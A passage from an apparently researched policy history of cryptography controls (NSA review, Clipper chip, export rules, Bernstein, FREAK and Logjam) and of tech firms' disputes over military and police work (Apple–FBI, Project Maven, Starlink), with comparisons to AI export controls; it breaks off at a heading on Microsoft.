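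The Patent Office had the legal power to order inventors to keep their work secret. In 1978 it used that power against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. If he disclosed the invention, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date and did not tell him how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests, the government lifted both orders before the end of the year.

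### Inman's proposals and prepublication review

Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA in the same month as Meyer's letter. His senior staff told him he could do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade companies and universities to cooperate. Inman tried legislation first, and his lawyers drafted a bill creating a US Cryptologic Board that could hold back sensitive material for up to five years, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Johnson calls the bill "basically dead on arrival", because both Congress and President Carter's White House wanted less Pentagon control over trade and research.

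Inman then went to the University of California at Berkeley to argue his case. For an hour neither side listened to the other, until the vice chancellor asked the faculty what they would do if Inman were telling the truth about the danger. The discussion improved, and the faculty asked for an honest broker. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director, in which he called for dialogue but said that the government might sometimes have to restrict extremely sensitive work.

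The NSA also tried to gain influence through research funding. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American basic research, that publishing the likely results of proposals from Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security. He suggested that the two men approach the NSA for money. The foundation funded Adleman anyway, but required him to show it any results that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days for an answer. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a milder version.

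The Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education set up in 1980, served as a neutral mediator. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 they recommended a voluntary system. The US government's 2026 framework for reviewing AI models before release is also voluntary on paper. Under the group's system, authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. If the NSA asked for changes, it would explain why as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could still publish whatever the panel decided.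 Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

About 46 papers had gone through the system when Wallerstein wrote in 1982. The NSA found a security problem in two of them, and the parties settled both to everyone's satisfaction. Johnson reports that the reviewers asked for very few changes and that the NSA even helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir, who thanked the agency.

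The NSA was still unhappy, mainly because it feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through. The fear was reasonable, because submission was voluntary and the author of such a paper might have the strongest reasons to publish quickly. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law journal article that called for legislation, judged that the voluntary system had failed. The system probably faded because the field outgrew it. Wallerstein describes a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, publishing fewer than 100 papers a year. A system based on personal goodwill could cover a group of that size, but not newcomers, commercial programmers or foreigners. A study cited by Johnson counted 1,952 encryption products across 33 countries by March 1994.

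### The Clipper chip

The government next turned from research to a commercial product. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the recollections of a cryptographer who then worked for AT&T, officials worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, and the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to the new design and promised to buy a large number of the devices at more than $1,000 each, and AT&T recalled the DES version.

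The White House announced the new system on 16 April 1993. ACM (1994), a report for the Association for Computing Machinery, quotes its description as "a voluntary program to improve security and privacy of telephone communications" that would also meet the legitimate needs of law enforcement. The central component was a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper. It worked as follows:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key, the unit key. The government split a copy of the unit key into two shares and gave one to each of two escrow agencies, of which NIST was one. Combining the shares by XOR restored the key, but one share alone was useless.
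2. For each call, the two phones agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key. The chips used it to encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA.
3. The calling chip also sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. This held the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all the chips.
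4. The receiving chip checked the field and would not decrypt the call without a valid one.
5. Police with authority for a wiretap recorded the call and the field, and used the family key to read the serial number. They took the number to the two agencies, combined the shares into the unit key, recovered the session key with it and decrypted the call.

NIST (1994) argued that most Americans using telephones, fax machines and cellular phones had minimal privacy protection. It said that escrow was voluntary and would give them very secure communications, and that no other available technology could do this while preserving lawful wiretaps. This was a serious argument, because an 80-bit key has about 17 million times as many possible values as a DES key, and a caller who had been using no encryption would be much safer from everyone except the police, who could already tap the line.

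Critics asked why criminals would choose a system that the government had announced it could decrypt. They also doubted that the agencies could protect a database of everyone's keys, which would be a valuable target for foreign spies. Nobody outside government could examine Skipjack, which the NSA had designed in secret. After DES, that was hard to accept on trust, even though the NSA's secret advice on the DES tables had turned out to be good. The scheme was also less voluntary than it sounded, because companies could export Clipper products freely while the government limited the key lengths of other exported encryption.

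### Blaze's finding

Matt Blaze wanted to know how the chip stopped people from using Skipjack while withholding the access field. The NSA gave him sample cards containing a related chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish whatever he found. He published his findings in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994).

A receiving chip does not have the caller's unit key, so it cannot check whether the encrypted session key in the field is genuine. It can only test the checksum, which depends on the session key and on a starting value for the message. Because the checksum has only 16 bits, a random 128-bit field passes the test about once in 65,536 tries. A caller could feed random fields to their own chip until one passed, after about 65,536 attempts on average, and send that one. The other phone would accept it and encrypt the call with Skipjack, but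 police who decrypted the field would get meaningless data. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the number of tries to about 4.3 billion, but the field's three parts already filled all 128 bits.

NIST replied that the system had clearly met its basic design objective. AT&T replied that in its telephones the chip generated the field during the call, and the user could not get at it. This was a fair point, because a cheat would have had to open the telephone and rewire it. But it did not apply to the cards Blaze had tested, which the NSA intended for email and stored data. Schneier's textbook describes another trick that did not depend on the checksum, in which a caller sends someone else's valid field, so that police trace the conversation to an innocent person.

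Blaze's result made the front page of the New York Times, but he thinks the scheme would have failed anyway. Software was becoming able to encrypt at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required special hardware. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it. Officials tried again under the name "key recovery", then gave up by the end of the decade and relaxed the export rules. In 1998 the NSA published Skipjack.

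Police had warned that unrestricted encryption would help criminals and terrorists. Blaze points to the official count of wiretaps for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. That figure leaves out any wiretap that agents didn't request because they expected encryption, and it dates from before encrypted messaging apps became common. According to Blaze, the unencrypted text, or the key to it, is nearly always available on a computer somewhere, and investigators had learned to look for it there.

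## Encryption export controls, 1991 to 2000, and their later costs

In the early 1990s, a company needed the U.S. government's permission to sell encryption abroad, whereas buying a telephone with a Clipper chip was voluntary. The State Department treated most encryption products as munitions, alongside missiles and explosives, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Americans could legally buy and use any encryption at home, but the export rules weakened the encryption products they got, and some of that weakness lasted until 2015.

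### Export-grade encryption

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study Congress requested, describes how ITAR worked. The State Department could refuse a licence on very general grounds and take as long as it needed to decide, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods with both civilian and military uses, were looser. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreign companies already sold something equivalent. Vendors therefore wanted their products moved from the State Department's list to Commerce's.

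Vendors usually achieved this by weakening the product. Under a 1992 agreement between the government and the Software Publishers Association, mass-market software qualified for Commerce's list if it used one of two commercial ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key. People called this "export-grade" encryption. Programs often use public-key cryptography to agree on the secret key for a session, and exportable programs could use public keys of at most 512 bits for this, a limit that mattered more in the long run than the 40-bit one.

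The council's committee could find no analysis behind the 40-bit figure and suspected a political compromise. The State Department set out the detailed conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment. Officials agreed that the world's financial system deserved encryption of any strength, so they made an exception for banks' money transactions.

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered that control of non-military encryption exports move to the Commerce Department, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the order into effect. The move relaxed controls less than it seemed to. Commerce did not have to consider foreign supply when it judged encryption exports, because Clinton had determined that they could harm national security even where foreign companies sold comparable products,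 and that no court could examine the matter without exposing secrets.

For two years, the new rules let a company export 56-bit encryption products if it promised to develop or market "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user knowing. The company had to submit a business and marketing plan and meet the plan's milestones every six months to keep the privilege.

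### How long it took to break a key

Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long as trying every 40-bit key, and trying every 128-bit key takes 2^88 times as long.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, the kind Netscape's web browser used for online orders. It took him eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 an MIT student did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tried about 830,000 keys a second. The table compares that machine with the one the Electronic Frontier Foundation built in 1998, assuming that the time to try a key doesn't depend on its length. On average, a search finds the key after trying half of the possible keys.

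| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all, 1996 graphics computer | Time to try them all, 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 million billion | about 2,700 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years | about 10^20 years |

RSA Data Security ran public contests to show how weak the keys permitted for export were. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. In June 1997 volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet broke a 56-bit DES key after 96 days. A second volunteer group, distributed.net, broke another in 39 days in early 1998, and that July a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke one in 56 hours.

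These results contradicted the main forecast in the National Research Council's full report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The committee recommended that companies be able to export 56-bit DES easily. It expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only the most motivated and best-funded organisations could search so many keys. Two years later, a civil liberties group could do it. Even a computer a billion times as fast as the group's would need over 100 billion years to try every 128-bit key.

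### Signals intelligence and commerce

The government's threat model was about foreign targets. A State Department official told the courts that stronger encryption abroad would help terrorists, drug smugglers and foreign armed forces hide their communications. After talking to senior officials, the council's committee concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to help the government watch the industry. The officials accepted that they would be able to read less and less in the long run. The controls let them watch the industry because vendors that wanted to export had to show the government how their products worked.

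Companies and private users wanted to protect trade secrets, credit card numbers and medical records from foreign spies, competitors and criminals. One multinational told the committee about a break-in at its customer support offices in China, where intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had hindered this because a Chinese company owned the site.

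The controls also affected Americans. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit keys in the United States, but limited the free download to export-grade encryption because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans used the download. Other vendors found that supporting two versions of a product cost too much, so they sold the weaker one everywhere. The FBI, which worried that encryption would hinder wiretaps, told the committee that the controls had probably slowed the spread of encryption in the American market. Congress had never voted to restrict domestic encryption, but the export rules had some of the same effect.

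The committee found that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, because American companies dominated the software market and few foreign rivals built encryption into general-purpose products. Some of the foreign security products it looked at were poor, including a British program that accepted a single-character key. But major powers designed their own ciphers, which American export rules could not restrict. The controls worked best against people who used whatever encryption came with their software, a group that probably included many useful intelligence targets and a much larger number of ordinary customers.

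Officials and vendors also disagreed about basic facts, partly because they counted different things. Officials said they approved nearly every application, but vendors said they did not apply when officials had told them informally that the answer would be no. Officials described their relations with the industry as fairly harmonious, while some companies would criticise the rules only in confidence, for fear of hurting their next application. A regulator that doesn't see these withheld applications and complaints will tend to underestimate the damage it does.

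The committee recommended that the government relax export controls in stages but not abolish them, and pass no law banning any form of encryption domestically. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, and they concluded that people could debate the policy sensibly without classified material. The committee also thought that setting privacy against security was misleading, since encryption that protects companies from economic espionage, or a power grid from intruders, serves national security too. This seems right, but the conflict remains, because the same products would protect people whose messages the NSA wanted to read.

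### PGP and the printed page

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Somebody posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether to charge him with exporting a munition without a licence. In January 1996 prosecutors dropped the case without charging him or explaining why. By then a conviction would have punished Zimmermann but would not have taken PGP away from anyone who had it.

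The rules were also hard to apply to code on paper. In 1994 officials decided that Americans could freely export a cryptography textbook containing complete encryption programs, but needed a licence to export a disk holding the same programs. MIT Press used this distinction in 1995 by printing PGP's source code as a book. When Commerce took over, it kept the distinction but reserved the option to control printed code that a scanner could read easily. The distinction was hard to defend as security policy, since someone abroad could type in the program from the book. Officials probably kept it because restricting books would have made the free speech problem much worse.

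### Bernstein's argument

Daniel Bernstein raised that problem in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had designed an encryption method called Snuffle. In June 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish his paper on it and its human-readable source code. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. The district court ruled for him three times, and the government appealed.

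A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the last of these rulings by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion turned on prior restraint, a rule that makes a speaker get official permission before publishing. American courts presume that such rules violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Her argument had three steps:

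1. Source code is expression. A computer cannot run it directly until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine follows. Cryptographers use source code to explain methods precisely, much as mathematicians use equations.
2. The licensing rules gave officials unlimited discretion. They decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".
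3. The rules lacked the safeguards that the Supreme Court had required of film censors in 1965, including a short, fixed time for a decision and a prompt hearing before a judge. Officials had 90 days, but the clock stopped if they referred a case to the president, and applicants could not go to court afterwards.

The government replied that it was controlling what the software did, regardless of the ideas it contained. Fletcher rejected the notion that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove constitutional protection. She also noted that the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle posed an immediate danger to the nation, one of the few grounds that can justify a prior restraint.

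Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, compared source code to a tool for building an encryption machine and pointed out that most people who obtain it want to hide their messages and have no interest in reading the code. Because the rules also covered hardware, he considered them a general law about exports and thought Bernstein should have challenged only their effect on his own work.

Nelson was surely right about most users, but Bernstein had supplied extensive expert evidence that cryptographers communicate in code, and the government had not rebutted it. Snuffle also fit the government's argument poorly, because its code took up fewer than four printed pages and left out a component it needed to encrypt anything. Bernstein was partly making a political point. ITAR controlled encryption but not that component, and he wanted to show how easily the component could be turned into encryption.

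### What precedent remains

The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 Chief Judge Hug withdrew the opinion and announced that a larger panel would rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back in April 2000.

Bernstein continued to argue that the new rules were too strict. In October 2002, a government lawyer told the judge that officials would not enforce them against cryptographers working together at conferences, according to the Politech mailing list. The judge dismissed the case in 2003, only after the Bush administration had said it would not enforce parts of the rules (McCullagh, 2003). Brausch (2016), in the case summary *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, attributes the dismissal to Bernstein's lack of standing, meaning that the rules did not harm him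 enough to let him sue. According to Bernstein's site, cr.yp.to, the judge found the dispute not yet ripe. Either way, she did not decide whether the new rules were constitutional.

No court therefore has to follow the 1999 opinion, although lawyers still cite its reasoning. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* calls the district court's 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and free speech, but district court decisions do not bind other judges. Two later appeals court rulings are binding in their own circuits. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The Second Circuit took a similar view in 2001.

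The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, has since taken a narrower view of when code is protected speech. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote the opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), which concerned computer files for 3D-printing guns. According to the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the judges unanimously rejected the claim that the First Amendment protects all code and set out a five-factor test for deciding when it does. In April the court declined to rehear the case (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). In its August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argued that the appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech.

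### Why the government gave way in 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export encryption of any key length to businesses, individuals and other non-government customers, generally after a technical review. They could ship 30 days after filing a complete request unless officials objected. They could also export retail products to foreign governments. Programmers could post source code on the internet without review if they sent the government a copy or the address and charged no royalty on products that others built from the code. The bans on exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained.

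Foreign competition is the best-supported cause of the easing. In 1996 Clinton declared foreign supply irrelevant, but in October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration eased encryption exports to the European Union and eight other countries, this time including their governments. The bureau wrote that companies feared the EU would let encryption move freely among its members, and it promised to keep American exporters from losing out.

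Industry lobbying is hard to separate from the concern about foreign rivals, since the companies were the ones raising it. IBM, Microsoft, Sun, Hewlett-Packard and Citigroup sent the Bureau of Export Administration comments on the rule, but only after the government had made its decision.

The courts probably affected the part about source code. The White House announced its new policy on 16 September 1999, four months after Fletcher's ruling and two weeks before the court withdrew it. Exempting published code removed most of Bernstein's complaint and spared the government a ruling from the larger panel. But Fletcher had expressly left object code undecided, and even a complete victory for Bernstein would have freed only source code, not the finished commercial products that make up most of what companies sell. The bureau also cited the open-source approach as one reason for the exemption.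 Controlling code that volunteers wrote and shared over the internet would have been impractical anyway.

By this time the government's own plan had also lost its appeal. It had offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption in return for key recovery, but volunteers and the foundation's machine had shown that 56 bits was weak. The companies got the strong encryption exports they wanted, but the government kept its technical review of most commercial products, so it could still learn how they worked, which had been one of its original purposes.

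### FREAK and Logjam

Export-grade ciphers remained available after the rule changed so that old software could still connect. When a browser opens a connection using TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, it lists the ciphers it can use and the server picks one. Many server operators never turned off the export-grade options.

In March 2015 researchers, including a team at INRIA, disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could alter traffic between a browser and a server, for example on a public wireless network, could use it as follows:

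1. The browser asked for ordinary encryption. The attacker changed the request to one for export-grade RSA.
2. The server replied with a 512-bit public key, signed with its normal key to prove that the reply was genuine.
3. The browser should have rejected a key it had not asked for, but a bug in several widely used programs, including Apple's, made it accept.
4. The browser used the weak key to encrypt the secret from which both sides derived their session keys. The attacker broke the weak key, recovered the secret, and could then read or change everything that followed.

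An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can read the messages. In 2015, finding them for a 512-bit export key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same export key until restarted, so an attacker could break it once and use it repeatedly. Researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website. University of Michigan scans found that about 37 per cent of servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade RSA, as did about 10 per cent of the million most popular domains.

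Logjam followed in May 2015. It attacked the Diffie-Hellman method of agreeing on a secret, in which both sides do arithmetic with a shared prime number. The flaw was in the protocol itself, which had the server sign the numbers it sent but not the name of the cipher it had chosen. An attacker could therefore ask for the export-grade version and relabel the reply as ordinary encryption. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) reported that 8.4 per cent of the top million domains were vulnerable. Most of the work in breaking a 512-bit exchange depends only on the prime, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

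Programmers also contributed by writing the bug behind FREAK, and operators had 15 years to switch off the weak options. But those options existed only because of a policy the government had abandoned in 2000. There is no public evidence that criminals used either attack, and browser makers responded quickly. The policy's designers had weighed the loss of intelligence against the loss of exports, but they don't seem to have considered people who would be using the internet in 2015.

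### What carries over to AI

The largest difference is that PGP could run on anyone's computer, while most frontier models run on the developer's own machines and customers send in requests over the internet. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign users, the company could switch the models off the same day. Export control is therefore much stronger against a hosted model than it was against encryption software. Open-weight models are closer to PGP because an order can't retrieve the weights once a developer has published them, although running a large model takes far more hardware than running PGP did.

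Bernstein's free speech argument also applies only partly to AI. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because engineers write and discuss them as text, but not the weights. They compare weights to object code, because no one reads trillions of numbers to learn an idea. They go too far in saying that the Ninth Circuit ruled out protection for object code, since Fletcher gave no opinion on it. But their comparison seems sound, and the Third Circuit's decision makes it harder to claim that weights are speech simply because they are a kind of code. A developer that only sells access to a hosted model has an even weaker claim, because it is not publishing the model.

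Fletcher's complaints about procedure also apply to products that are not speech, since a company facing an order with no time limit, no published criteria and no prompt review has the same practical difficulty either way. Courts can consider such complaints under administrative law, but they usually defer to officials more than they do in prior restraint cases.

The export rules of the 1990s already treated showing software to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Restrictions on foreigners also affected Americans. Netscape could not tell who was downloading its software, so it gave downloaders weak encryption. Anthropic's shutdown had a similar result, but a hosted service can at least check its customers' identities, and its developer can restore full access for everyone once the order ends. Netscape could not strengthen the encryption in copies it had already given away.

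## Technology companies refuse and accept military and police work, 2016 to 2025

In 2000 the US government stopped trying to keep strong encryption out of ordinary products, and within fifteen years such encryption protected many people's phones. Apple went further in 2014 with software that encrypted an iPhone's contents in a way the company said it could not undo, so police with a warrant could hold a phone and still be unable to read it. The FBI called this "going dark", and in 2016 it asked a court to make Apple help it read a locked iPhone.

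### Apple and the FBI

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife Tafsheen Malik shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a gunfight with police later that day. The FBI found an iPhone 5C in Farook's car that belonged to his employer, the county health department. The FBI had a warrant to search the phone, and the department also agreed to a search. But Farook had set a numeric passcode, and the phone's software imposed delays after wrong guesses and could destroy the key to the data after ten.

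The government wanted to know what Farook had done in the weeks before the attack. The phone's online backups stopped on 19 October, and he had used it to communicate with some of the people he later killed, according to the U.S. Attorney for the Central District of California's *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016). On 16 February Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), which told Apple to help in three ways:

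1. Bypass or disable the auto-erase function.
2. Let the FBI submit guesses electronically.
3. Remove any delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself caused.

According to Apple's security guide, the hardware delay was about 80 milliseconds per guess. At that rate, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes and every six-digit passcode in about 22 hours. Apple had to be involved because the phone would accept only new software that Apple had digitally signed.

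The order included safeguards to limit the danger. The software would contain the phone's unique identifier so that it would run only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises while the FBI tried passcodes remotely. The company could also state its costs, and it had five business days to object.

Apple publicly objected the same day. Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) argued that the technique, once created, could be used on any number of phones, like a master key. Apple also worried that a court that could order this software might later order the company to intercept messages or turn on a phone's microphone. MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016) reports that Apple estimated in its formal motion that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, and that it would need a permanent "hacking" department if more demands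 followed.

Apple's comparison of the software to a master key was overstated, because anyone who stole the software and changed the identifier to match another phone would have invalidated Apple's signature. Apple had better reason to fear further orders, since prosecutors elsewhere had locked phones too. A tool that Apple's staff used every week would also have been harder to guard than one they used once and destroyed.

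The prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help agents install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The prosecutors drew three tests from that case and argued that Apple met them all: it was closely connected to the matter because it wrote and signed the software, the burden was reasonable, and nobody else could open the phone. They added that Apple had obeyed similar orders for phones with older software, and accused it of protecting its "business model and public brand marketing strategy". Business was probably part of Apple's motive, but a company that sells privacy can also fear for its customers.

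Another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, ruled against the government that month in a separate New York case. He held that the Act did not permit the order, and said he would have refused it as a matter of discretion even if it had (Orenstein, 2016). His ruling did not bind Pym, but it was a bad sign for the government, which had lost even though the New York phone ran older software that Apple could already get past.

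Pym never had to decide the dispute. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, prosecutors told her that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the iPhone. A week later, *Government's Status Report* (2016), filed by the U.S. Attorney for the Central District of California, said that the government had accessed the phone's data and no longer needed Apple's help. The court then vacated its order.

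The third test, that nobody else could open the phone, turned out to be the weak point. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found no evidence that the FBI already had a way in when it told Congress and the court that it needed Apple. But the FBI had not looked very hard. The unit in charge asked its partners only for tools they already had. The head of a second unit, which did hacking for national security cases, began calling vendors only after a meeting on 11 February, five days before the court application, though he knew that one of them was almost 90 per cent of the way to a solution. When that vendor succeeded, the head of the unit in charge was frustrated that the case against Apple could not go on, and asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" A senior FBI official had worried that the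 head of the unit in charge wanted a court victory more than the data. The FBI disputed part of this account, saying that the vendor had developed the method on its own.

*Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist’s iPhone* (Schneier, 2021) describes a Washington Post investigation that identified the vendor as Azimuth Security, a small Australian firm. Azimuth started from a flaw in open-source Mozilla code that Apple used to let people plug accessories into the phone. The FBI paid $900,000, according to The Next Web's *We finally know how the FBI unlocked the San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone* (2021). The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018) reported that the phone held work information and nothing about the plot.

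Apple kept its product as it was and the FBI got into the phone, but neither got a court ruling it could use in a later dispute. Apple's main advantages were its signing key and enough money to fight a long case. The government could go to court, and it could also buy hacking tools, which made Apple's refusal matter much less.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch. The project used AI to find and label objects in the footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a single analyst would have needed 85 years to review one day of images from one commercial satellite company in 2022.

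Google was an early partner and said its work was for "non-offensive" purposes. Many of its staff did not believe the distinction would last, since software that identifies people and vehicles can help someone choose targets. By April 2018, more than 3,000 had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the deal (Fortune, 2018). Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company was drafting ethical principles and that she was sorry it had signed the contract without them. The number of signatures reached about 4,000, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), and some employees resigned.

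On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year (Wakabayashi and Shane 2018, *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*). The Pentagon did not try to force the company to stay. Google earned most of its money elsewhere and needed to keep its AI engineers, who could easily find other jobs, so in this dispute the employees had more power over the company than the Pentagon did.

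Google published its principles six days later, listing four kinds of AI it would not build: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose broke widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) described the pledge fairly. The weapons clause covered only technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. A tool for labelling drone footage could arguably have passed that test, so the principles might not have stopped the contract that prompted them. Google also warned that the list "may evolve".

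After Google left Maven, Palantir, a data analysis company that had no such objections, took over as the main industry partner. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million, to more than $1 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). By then Maven could show commanders possible targets, rank the available weapons and pass on the order to strike. In one series of army exercises, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. CSIS also reports that it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. Google's staff kept the company out of this work for several years, but they probably did not slow the military much.

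In February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. Google's *Responsible AI* explained the change by citing global competition for AI leadership and arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google had in effect adopted the government's threat model, in which the main danger is a rival state getting ahead.

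Google staff objected again in April 2026, when the company was about to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Close to 600 signed a letter, but this time management went ahead, Fortune (2026) reported. Google has kept some limits, and it left a $100 million drone swarm contest in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. It will sell the military a general model but has been more reluctant to build a particular weapon. That difference may matter little on a classified network, where Google cannot see what the general model is doing.

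### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, became Ukraine's main battlefield connection soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. Ukrainian units used it to talk to one another, send drone video and direct artillery. Ukraine wanted coverage wherever its troops went, but SpaceX controls coverage area by area and can change it remotely at any time. Ukraine had no alternative of comparable quality.

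Two incidents in September 2022 raised the question of who controlled the war's communications. In the better known one, Ukrainian sea drones sent towards the Russian fleet in Crimea had no connection when they arrived. Walter Isaacson initially reported, in a 2023 biography, that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that there had been no coverage there to switch off, and that he had refused Ukraine's request to turn it on because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction.

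The second incident is more serious if it happened as described, because SpaceX would have withdrawn a service from soldiers in the middle of an operation, whereas any supplier might decline to extend one. Three unnamed people told Reuters that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a region Ukraine was trying to retake, according to Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* adds that the order covered the area around Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were attempting an encirclement. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine still took the city of Kherson in November 2022.

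Musk said he feared escalation, including a Russian nuclear strike. Some American officials shared that fear, but they had intelligence reports and answered to Congress, while Musk was deciding as the owner of a company. SpaceX also set limits publicly. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon.

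In response, the Pentagon began buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which it confirmed in June 2023 without publishing the terms. That September, after the Crimea story came out, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available in wartime before it could rely on them.

The supplier rules in the White House's 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 address the same fear. Starlink is a closer precedent for AI than Apple or Maven, because a lab that hosts its own model could cut off one customer as easily as SpaceX could cut off one district. The precedent is weaker when the model runs on the Pentagon's own classified systems, because the developer may be unable to cut off access there.

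### Microsoft and Unit 8200

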